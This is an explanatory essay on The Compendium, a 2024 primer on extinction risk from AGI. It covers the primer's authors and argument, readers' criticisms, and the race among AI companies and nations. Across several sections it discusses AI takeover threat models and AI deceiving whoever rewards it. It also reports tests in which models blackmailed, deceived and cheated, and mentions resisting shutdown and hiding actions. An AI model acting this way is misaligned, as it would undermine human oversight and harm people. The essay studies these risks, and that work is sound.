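# The Compendium: a 2024 primer on extinction risk from AGI

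## What is The Compendium, who wrote it, and for whom?

The Compendium is a free online introduction to the risk of human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in October 2024 for readers with no technical background. They argue that companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control, that current research and policy will not prevent a disaster, and that ordinary people should help stop the race.

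*Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026), an essay from the Buddhism and AI Initiative, traces the worry about extinction from AI back to 1965, when I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for what would happen once a machine could design machines better than itself. Hobbyists took up the idea on mailing lists in the 1990s. Shane Legg, who took part in one of those lists, co-founded DeepMind, the first company set up to build general-purpose AI, in 2010. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to the general public, and in May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The claim was therefore familiar when The Compendium appeared in 2024, but its authors thought that newcomers still lacked a full explanation.

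### Contents and versions

In their announcement of The Compendium, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues conceded that others had already made most of its points. They wanted to add a single document that set out the whole worldview. They called it a "living document", promised to update it as they changed their minds, and asked critics to say where the argument lost them. On the site's front page, they warn that "it would be game over" if companies succeed in creating AIs that outsmart humanity.

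After an introduction that starts from human evolution, the text runs in seven parts:

- the state of AI today, including how companies make current systems and what limits their growth
- intelligence, and whether there is any scientific reason to think machines cannot reach the human level
- catastrophe, the route from AGI to extinction
- safety, the technical problem of keeping such systems under control
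- governance, the laws and institutions that might restrain the builders
- the race to AGI, with the people behind it sorted into five groups
- what readers can do.

The authors regarded the October 2024 text as version 1 and were discussing changes soon after publication. The text compared the electricity consumption of data centres that train AI with the yearly use of about 1,000 American households, but a reader calculated that the largest clusters of the time drew as much power as some 121,000. The authors said they would check the figures and correct them if necessary. They acknowledged that a comparison of the cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had probably mixed up two sizes of the model. They also agreed to review a passage on reports of deception by OpenAI's o1 model, and said they were working on the extinction argument, which several readers had found too thin.

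Version 2 was to include larger projects for people already experienced in the field. It might also have restored a closing section on how the recommended actions add up to preventing extinction. The authors cut that section from version 1 because they could not make it clear enough in time. No announcement of a version 2 has turned up, nor has a list of revisions showing which fixes were made, so quotations in early reviews may differ from the wording on the site.

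### The authors

The five came from two organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. Conjecture was a start-up for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded it, according to the Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)*. Its first research plans covered new ways of thinking about large language models, methods for interpreting their inner workings, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Scammell and the three founders wrote a retrospective on its first eight months. Shimi wrote about how alignment researchers should reason, and in 2022 he ran Refine, an incubator that tried to produce new independent researchers.

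Leahy is the best known of them and did most of the public talking about The Compendium. He had earlier built the kind of system he warns about. In 2019, as a student, he set up equipment in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, while OpenAI was holding back the full version. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to reproduce OpenAI's larger GPT-3 and release the results openly. One of its models, GPT-J-6B, was the largest open model of its type when it came out in 2021.

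Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bills for Britain and the United States, runs media campaigns and tries to persuade politicians to act on extinction risk. ControlAI's undated *About Us* page lists him as chief executive and Shimi as a policy researcher. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, and announced in March of that year that the project was drawing to a close. He had become ControlAI's US Director by the time of a 2026 podcast interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*.

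### Why they wrote it

Leahy gave his reasons in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast interview released on 22 November 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He began by saying that the idea was his and that he had "roped everyone else in", but that he had probably not contributed the most.

The first reason was that the arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and he wanted them in one place. The second was that specialists had written most of them for other specialists, in needless jargon, and the arguments often worked only if the reader accepted some further philosophy. Both reasons match the joint announcement, in which Leahy and colleagues aim at non-technical readers who know nothing about AI. They write that these readers should come away understanding the current landscape,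 the race and what is at stake.

It is unclear how accessible The Compendium is to newcomers. One of its authors described the intended reader as somebody with little background in AI safety, and the text invites people with more background to get in touch directly. However, Jones (2023), in *Introductory Resources on AI Risks*, a reading list for the Future of Life Institute that was later updated with newer works, lists The Compendium under "deeper dives" and magazine articles under the basics.

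Leahy's third reason is the contentious one, and it does not appear in the announcement. He believed that several people and organisations deserved criticism that nobody had made clearly in public, because those who knew enough to make it had conflicts of interest. He said he could make it because his money did not really depend on anyone. He can fairly claim independence from the organisations he criticises, but hardly neutrality, since one of the authors heads a campaigning body.

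Leahy wanted the criticism to "drive a wedge". He gave the example of people from the AI safety movement who visit policymakers in Washington and tell them that AI could kill everybody. When the alarmed policymakers ask whether they should ban it, the visitors say no. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that policymakers find this very confusing, and he explains it by saying that the movement contains two camps. One thinks it acceptable to build AGI as long as the right people are in charge. He associates this camp with Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, though he grants that some people in those circles do want to stop AGI from causing massive harm. The other camp does not want companies to build AGI at all.

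Both camps talk about extinction, so each takes the other for an ally. Leahy thinks this mistake ruins any attempt to coordinate, because people who don't know they disagree make plans together and later feel betrayed. Driving a wedge means showing them the disagreement so they can argue it out and perhaps settle it. Leahy himself said that no private corporation should build AGI, at least in the foreseeable future. He said that democracy, not he, should decide whether humanity ever builds it, and he thought it close to evil for anyone to force the choice on everyone else by building AGI first.

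### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and Leahy and colleagues use two in their summary. They first describe it as artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. Three paragraphs later, they write that AI will "functionally be AGI" once it can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer. *The Race to AGI*, ControlAI's shorter statement of much the same case, describes AGI as able to do the same intellectual tasks as humans, while *Timeline of the AGI Movement* uses the phrase "match or exceed".

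The argument needs the second sense, in which AI matches people at computer work. People do AI research on computers, so a system that can do all such work can also do the research that produces better AI. This is how the authors get from AGI to something far beyond it. If AGI exceeded humans by definition, the argument would assume part of what it is meant to show. The second sense also leaves out physical work, so a system that could not lay bricks would still count. The next step depends only on the system's ability to do AI research, so an AI that could do little else would serve the authors' argument nearly as well.

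*Superintelligence* is AI that surpasses humans across intellectual tasks, and the authors expect it to follow quickly from AGI. ControlAI's definitions vary slightly. *What is AI Extinction Risk?* describes AI vastly smarter than the brightest individuals and more capable than any organisation or country, while *The Race to AGI* compares it with humanity's collective intelligence.

The authors use *godlike AI* to mean a further stage, at which AI is so far beyond humanity that people could neither resist nor direct it. "Godlike" refers to its power, which ControlAI describes as an ability to shape matter and energy that would look godlike beside human engineering. The authors' summary gives no measurement for separating superintelligence from godlike AI, and the two are best understood as regions on one scale.

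*Alignment* means getting an AI system to act on the goals, preferences and ethical principles that people intend. This requires more than obedience, because people seldom state everything they care about when they give an instruction, and because they disagree about what they want. ControlAI therefore treats alignment as a harder version of the problem societies already have of making companies and governments serve the citizens who depend on them.

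### The argument in outline

With these terms in place, the authors' case runs in six steps.

1. AI is improving quickly because companies keep adding chips, data, electricity and money. They need no new scientific insight to continue, and they do not have to understand the systems they produce.
2. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so nobody can show that this progress must stop short of the human level. The best available guide is what people can observe, which is AI passing one human benchmark after another. On that evidence AGI is coming.
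3. AGI will be able to do AI research. It will therefore improve AI much faster than people can, first to superintelligence and then to godlike AI.
4. People will be powerless to control AI of that kind. Unless they have solved alignment beforehand, it will reshape the world with no regard for them and humanity will die out, even though the AI bears no malice.
5. Solving alignment would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes and billions or trillions of dollars, and there is probably too little time. Current safety research is not on track to do it. Current governance cannot stop the race either, in part because the companies in the race have co-opted many of the efforts to restrain them.
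6. Humanity must therefore oppose the race, along with the belief that drives it, that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power. It must build global institutions mature enough to govern the technology. The authors think this is far off but possible, and they ask the public to help.

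## Why does it expect AGI to end in human extinction?

### More resources, little understanding

The argument starts with the current method of making AI, which Leahy and colleagues call "brute-force" because developers can usually get a better model by training a bigger network on more data with more chips.

Leahy says developers therefore grow AI rather than write it. He explained the difference to the Future of Life Institute with a story about the Oracle database, which large companies use to store their records. According to a former Oracle employee, it has about 20 million lines of poorly documented code, and its behaviour depends on thousands of switches that interact in ways nobody understands. A programmer who adds a feature changes a few lines, waits days while machines run millions of tests, finds that thousands of them fail, and then fiddles with the switches until they all pass.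 Leahy is certain that the code contains serious security flaws that Oracle could never find.

Ordinary software, such as Oracle's database, eventually becomes too tangled to improve, which at least limits what it can do. Leahy thinks neural networks, the webs of learned numbers inside modern AI models, largely avoid this limit. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so developers have no separate functions to test and can only test the whole system and look at its scores. But they can still make it more capable by adding data and chips.

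His interviewer objected that these flaws had not stopped OpenAI from selling a useful chatbot for years. Leahy answered that society had already suffered serious harm, for instance from more convincing scams, and that people can tolerate mistakes in a chatbot that they could not accept in a system that controls governments or armies. That is fair, but it means the argument for extinction risk depends on AI becoming far more capable, as well as on these flaws.

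Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth in the supply of chips has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

It is harder to test whether progress needs new insights, because AI has begun to supply them. One example is Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some set of n true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and in 1999 two computer scientists proposed that every method must take exponential time. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly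 than n. An internal Claude model discovered it, and the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human intervention. The paper's page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts", which is close to what Leahy means by something grown.

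Anthropic also described a result that owed much to sheer effort. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Asked again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new bound related to the problem. If computing power can produce insights, The Compendium's contrast between the two matters less than it did in 2024. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since a computer can often check the answer.

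### From tasks to AGI

The Compendium expects this growth to reach the human level on the grounds that intelligence consists of many smaller abilities. Leahy, who was running Conjecture at the time, used his own job as an example. He talked to people, guessed what they were thinking, reasoned about products and the economy, made decisions and wrote. Chatbots could already do many of these tasks in 2024, but they lacked the memory and consistency to replace him. He expected developers to close the gaps one by one. He did not think that models were missing some separate ingredient called "agency" or "planning", because he thought such words either refer to something measurable, at which models are improving, or mean nothing.

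This step is weaker than it sounds. If humanity has no theory of intelligence, as The Compendium says, then nobody knows whether the list of tasks is complete, or whether a system that can do each task separately could do the whole job. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that a real science of intelligence would let us state, for example, how intelligent a system must be to drive a car. Computer scientists have something like this for sorting, a proof that any method based on comparisons needs on the order of n log n steps to sort n items. AI developers have only scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. Leahy compares these to the work of Victorian naturalists who found patterns in the sizes of insects without knowing any genetics. His confidence that AGI is coming is therefore based on the trend.

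Trends can stall near the end. The interviewer said he had decided at 18 not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close, and he wondered whether the last percent of reliability would delay AI agents too. Leahy replied with a hypothetical case in which progress doubles every two years and has taken a century to reach 3 units. At a constant linear rate, 100 units would be some 3,000 years away, but five more doublings would give 96 units in ten years. This works only if ability does double at a steady rate, and Leahy offered no measurement to show that.

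Developments in the two years since have so far matched his expectations. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within one year in AI's autonomy, skill at cyberattacks and ability to speed up AI research. AI still cannot do some of the tasks on the list. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

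### How fast AGI would improve itself

An AI that can do any computer task can do AI research. Leahy lists its advantages over human researchers: it could run as thousands or millions of copies, work many times faster, never tire, and share whatever one copy learned with all the others. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence within about six months. The Compendium gives a similar pace for what follows, with AI going from "about as smart as humanity" to beyond all human science in weeks or months.

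The supply of chips makes this pace hard to reach. Every copy needs hardware, and at the growth rates Epoch AI reports, a few weeks of new chips would make little difference, so most of the gain would have to come from better algorithms. Leahy believes that undiscovered algorithms could be ten to a million times more efficient than today's methods, and that human-level AI might fit on a laptop. His reason is that he knows of no theorem that rules this out, which is weak evidence. The 3-SAT result makes it more plausible that AI can find methods people have missed for decades, but a method for logic problems may not help in training neural networks.

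Several readers expected something more gradual. The Compendium compares people checking the research of superhuman AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader thought it would be more like smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter colleagues, with the advantage that the reviewers could read all their colleagues' unfinished reasoning and test them in extreme situations.

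Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, makes the same case in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He does not expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage, because training a new model is so expensive and improvement has been so smooth. He concludes that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. Leahy grants that this could work if companies stopped after each model until they understood it completely. He says they instead take the largest step they think they can get away with, like a chemist hurrying to mix the biggest possible explosive.

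Gradual progress helps only if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who favours improving safeguards step by step, warned in the same article that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. A slow rise would still end in godlike AI if nobody stopped it, but it would give people more time to prepare. The Compendium is pessimistic largely because it holds that people have too little time.

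### Would powerful AI destroy humanity?

The Compendium says that powerful entities control weaker ones, and that the weaker ones can fight back only to the extent that the powerful ones are less powerful than they seemed. It gives the example of an average chess player rated 1,200, who it says has a one-in-a-million chance against a grandmaster rated 2,500 and essentially none against the best program, rated 3,600. The standard rating formula gives somewhat better odds, though the player would still almost certainly lose. The weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings, which comes to about 1 in 1,800 against the grandmaster and one in a million against the program.

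Chess is also a closed game with no hidden information or luck. One reader pointed out that the real world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can ruin even a very powerful AI's predictions. That should give humanity better odds than the chess player has, but people would face the same chaos and be less able to cope with it.

The same reader had a better objection. Generals command enough force to overthrow most governments, but in most countries they seldom try, even though nobody can read or edit their minds. A small driver can control an enormous dump truck. A weaker party can be in charge of a stronger one if the stronger one has a "cockpit" and somebody sits in it. The Compendium therefore also has to show that alignment will fail before it can conclude that AGI's power will lead to catastrophe.

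Another reader answered that American generals don't stage coups because a coup takes coordination, and their subordinates would report them. The same objection could be raised against The Compendium. People who imagine "the AI" seizing power may be treating a billion copies as one agent, when the copies would also have to organise themselves, avoid detection and keep power. Another commenter replied that copies of one model have an advantage no human conspiracy has, because they begin with the same learned numbers and very similar values, and fine-tuning can change millions of them as a unit. That seems right for one model, but it is less clear for rival models from different companies, which might check one another.

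The reader who raised the coordination problem did expect AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power. But he expected them to get it lawfully, and people to keep a place through trade, tradition and improvements to their own minds. His critics doubted that trade would protect anyone once AI labour cost less than human labour. The owners of AI might then want only people's land and other resources, as English landowners did when they enclosed the commons.

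The Compendium compares the fate of a powerless humanity to the Holocene extinction, the continuing loss of species that humans have caused. People usually wiped out other animals without hating them, while pursuing their own goals, and Leahy and colleagues expect godlike AI to be just as indifferent to humans. They made the comparison again in a March 2025 podcast, under the name "intelligence domination".

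But people also build nature reserves, and some are trying to bring back the mammoth. A reader who made this point argued that concern for animals has grown along with human intelligence, so the analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used such comparisons, including human intelligence and corporations, to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the comparisons. Most of the comparisons do not support a probability above 50%. Analogies of this kind are a good reason to worry about extinction, but they don't show that it is likely.

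AI also differs from early humans in that it learns from the writings of the species it might displace. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately". In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever do so. But a model that understands human values may not act on them. One reader of The Compendium noted that models learn to imitate every sort of character in their training data, including villains, and that developers only later train them to avoid the bad ones, which a malicious prompt might bring back. Researchers who set out to provoke misbehaviour have seen models blackmail, deceive and cheat.

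### Why alignment is so hard

Leahy describes superintelligence as a filter. Once it controls what happens, human values affect the future only if they get through it. The Compendium argues that getting them through requires people to find out what they value, which is hard enough for one person. Whole societies would then have to reconcile values across cultures and religions that disagree about immigration, the role of the state and morality itself. Finally, people would need to predict the consequences of their actions, which The Compendium says calls for better science in every technical field. If any of this goes wrong, The Compendium expects the future to be controlled by AI that defends "a shadow of what we actually care about".

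Leahy thinks rewarding good behaviour will not be enough, because an intelligent creature can learn to deceive whoever gives the rewards. His example is a dog that gets breakfast from one owner and then begs the other for more.

To get around the problem of disagreement, a reader proposed that developers align AI to a constitution with rules for settling conflicts between values and for amending the constitution itself. People and AI could then improve their values together over time. Nobody would have to agree on a final list of values, just as citizens of a democracy don't. To address the problem of prediction, the reader suggested drawing on the AI's existing knowledge of a plan's effects.

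This is a good answer to the demand for a fixed set of values. Anthropic already guides its Claude models with a written constitution, and Transformer notes that the approach depends on models understanding words such as "harmless". But the AI would still have to follow the constitution, and answer questions about its plans honestly, once it was far more capable than the people who wrote the rules. Conitzer explores that difficulty by supposing that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. He writes fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants in various ways, including one who builds a bridge for the colony. Humans have options that no ant could have thought of or written a rule about, and Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory way for the ants to have aligned them.

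### The gap between misalignment and extinction

Several readers complained that The Compendium never shows why misalignment would be bad enough to kill everyone. The chapter on catastrophe ends with the question of why godlike AI would escape control and not care about humanity. The next chapter explains why alignment is difficult, but attempts to solve a difficult problem can fail only partly. One reader asked why an AI whose values differed only slightly from human ones would do far more harm as it grew more powerful. Another found no detailed argument for extinction beyond the comparison of AI to a smarter species, and suggested that the summary warn readers not to expect one.

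One of the authors replied that they had heard this much more often from very technical readers than from non-technical ones. That explains why the gap survived into the first version, but it doesn't fill it. Newcomers may be less likely to notice a missing step, but they don't all accept the conclusion. Another reader said that family and friends nearly always first asked why an AGI would do something as extreme as killing everyone.

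Some specialists who take the danger seriously treat loss of control and extinction as separate events. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and that most people "could die" if that happens. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, with around a 25% chance of extinction. On those figures, The Compendium could be right about everything up to the loss of control and still be wrong about extinction.

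### What specialists thought in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, with AGI defined as systems able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical work. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

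Most of these people had already decided that such risks deserve their attention, so their answers are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Opinion outside such meetings varies even more. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

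Some researchers have become less worried. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, he finds current models better aligned than he expected and is hopeful about using weaker, trusted AI to monitor stronger AI. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also thinks safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and will not do so without regulation.

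According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Most of these figures are far higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft or a reactor. The Compendium's argument implies a much higher risk still, with extinction the expected result of continuing on the current course.

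The most extreme estimates differ even more. Axios reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

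## What does it say about the race and about existing safety efforts?

### Who is racing

Leahy and his co-authors don't think money alone explains the race to AGI. Their chapter on the race sorts the people involved into five groups by motive. Leahy described the groups in his interview with the Future of Life Institute and said that they overlap.

- *Utopists* want to build AGI first because they think they are the right people to use it to bring about a wonderful future. Leahy puts Anthropic here, with many people at OpenAI and in effective altruism. He names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist.
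- *Big Tech* companies want power and can see that AI brings it. Amazon backs Anthropic, Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Google owns DeepMind.
- *Accelerationists* regard technology as good in itself and oppose whatever would slow it. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* gives the example of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" attacks people who worry about "tech ethics".
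- *Zealots* would be glad to see AI replace humanity, either as a superior species or because they think people deserve it. Leahy says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting AI to wipe humans out. He also names the AI scientists Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, but thinks the group is small.
- *Opportunists* go wherever there is money and influence. Before AI, according to Leahy, they were in blockchain.

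Leahy says utopists started the race in small companies, at a time when a Wall Street analyst would have seen no sense in it. Training then became so expensive that they needed rich partners. According to *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in 2014, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. The timeline supports The Compendium's account but isn't independent of it, since The Compendium is one of its three main sources.

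Leahy also thought that Big Tech was absorbing the utopists. That has not happened to Anthropic, which has gone public and was trading at about $99 a share at the end of November 2026, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The wider claim, that money now keeps the race going, has held up better.

Leahy fears the utopists more than Big Tech. He considers Big Tech more evil but also more predictable, and so easier to regulate, whereas people who believe in a good enough utopia can justify anything. He adds that anyone worried enough to refuse to build AGI would not be working at these companies, so he gives the companies' leaders' reassurances no more weight than an oil executive's views on climate change. That is a good reason to discount what insiders say, but it also applies to groups that campaign against AGI, because they attract people who already fear it.

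Some critics who reject the extinction argument also attribute the race to ideology. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that it grew out of seven connected ideologies. Torres's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traces the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics. Gebru and Torres regard AGI largely as a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, while The Compendium treats it as real and close. They still oppose building it, partly because nobody could properly test such an open-ended system for safety, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains.

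The writer Ozy Brennan has criticised Gebru and Torres for treating different philosophies as one movement and for taking thought experiments out of context. Shared origins are a poor guide to what people want now. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* points out that the man who did most to warn the world about extinction from AI also helped to launch DeepMind. The Compendium is less open to Brennan's criticism because it sorts people by what they want from AGI, but its utopist group still includes effective altruists who disagree about whether anyone should build it.

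### The builders' own reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives reasons for building AI that partly fit the utopist label. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He argues that refusing to build AI would deny people such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices.

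In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this strategy works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

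The Compendium accuses Anthropic of breaking its word on this point. It contrasts the company's statement that it generally doesn't publish certain work, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress, with its release of powerful Claude models. A reader who looked up the passage found that the quotation leaves out context. Anthropic went on to say that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and released later versions once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The reader also took "publish" to mean publishing methods. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but Anthropic's competitors still speed up in response to its models.

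The other companies also talk about benefits and rivals. Google DeepMind says that AGI could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would lead in AI, with no third option.

Leahy says the people who will kill everybody are those who argue that a careful builder must reach AGI before a careless one. He blames incentives more than wickedness, because a company that dropped out would leave the race to those who cared less. He says a company in the race should go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that will listen, admit that it is trapped, and ask for help in stopping everyone at once.

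Amodei has since moved closer to the Compendium's position. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace, set jointly by democratic governments and industry, and for coordination with China. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies supported a slowdown. But Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and says that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

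Leahy also compares the companies to tobacco firms, which kept asking for more studies to delay regulation. He recalls a hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival and assumed it referred to jobs. By Leahy's account, Altman agreed. But tobacco firms spent decades denying that cigarettes killed people, while the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. The charge that the companies resist regulation in private is harder to settle. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's objections to the European Union's AI Act show bad faith only if the Act's rules were reasonable, a question The Compendium did not examine.

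### Racing China

Leahy and colleagues expected governments to join the race soon, and accused companies of stoking conflict between nations to justify it. They were objecting to the *entente strategy*, the proposal that the United States and its allies secure a lead over China in advanced AI. Leahy associated the strategy with Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and parts of the think tank RAND, and said they were deceiving the American government into a race.

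He offered no evidence that they disbelieve what they say. In a 2026 paper on the two countries' prospects, Anthropic openly argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that they should avoid helping China catch up. Leahy also called the strategy a recent escalation that had hardly existed two years before. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the change slightly earlier, to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about AI misuse narrowed to a worry about China.

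Leahy draws a parallel with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Critics warned that the Soviet Union might attack before the shield was finished. Leahy thinks China would have a similar motive to attack if it believed the United States was about to build AGI and use it to destroy the Chinese state. He adds that an AGI race, like a nuclear war, has no winner.

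His interviewer replied that few people want the present Chinese government to rule the world forever. Leahy accepted that the argument deserved an answer, but said it was wrong because the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Leahy denied that this second condition holds for AGI. He said that if China builds it, everyone dies, and if the United States races as well, everyone dies slightly sooner.

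Whether he is right depends on how likely alignment is, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an aligned AGI is worth 1 to us if we build it and 0.5 if our rival does, and a disaster is worth 0. The rival is already racing. If we race too, we win half the time, so an aligned AGI is worth 0.75 to us on average, but racing makes alignment less likely.

| Our choice | Chance that alignment succeeds | Average worth if it does | Expected value |
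|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Race, and haste does great harm | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Race, and haste does little harm | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

With these values, racing is the better choice as long as the chance of alignment stays above about 0.27. Leahy puts the chance near zero in every row, so racing gains nothing. A supporter of the entente strategy could accept his reasoning and reject only that number. If the value placed on a rival's AGI rises from 0.5 to 0.8, holding back is slightly better than racing (0.32 to 0.315), even when haste does little harm.

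Leahy's best criticism of the other side is that it often ignores the odds of solving alignment. He says that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay on the race, argued carefully that AGI was coming but merely assumed that people would muddle through on alignment. A reader of The Compendium also questioned whether a Western lead would last long enough to solve the hard parts of alignment.

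The table also leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back. Leahy complains that people who favour racing treat this as impossible. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". China's account said that the two countries should always keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement. These statements fall far short of an agreement not to build AGI, but they make it harder to dismiss cooperation outright.

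### Policies that wait for danger

The Compendium calls policy that restricts AI only after someone has shown it to be dangerous a *reactive framework*. It argues that this reverses the usual burden of proof, since the law normally requires safeguards on hazardous products before anyone gets hurt. It also argues that a frightening event is unlikely to lead people to agree. Whenever AI masters a new skill, people tend to decide that the skill was never "real AI", and The Compendium predicts the same disputes over dangerous abilities.

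Waiting for safety to improve has worked in some industries. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that getting there took decades. *The Compendium* argues that humanity does not have decades to make AGI safe.

The Compendium's main example of the reactive framework is the *responsible scaling policy*, a developer's own commitment to add safeguards when its models reach stated levels of capability. The Compendium objects that these policies contain no plan for governments to enforce them and that companies can rewrite them at will.

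A reader replied that such policies are proactive, because companies choose the thresholds before any model reaches them. The original proposal, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, supports this by defining a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. So "reactive" is misleading about the timing. The complaint about the burden of proof still holds, because a developer can keep going until its own tests show a problem. One of The Compendium's authors also asked what would happen after a test showed danger, since most of what should follow would need government intervention on the scale of *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan.

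The same reader defended the right to make changes, arguing that companies should improve these policies before governments turn them into law. Governments have since begun to do that. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

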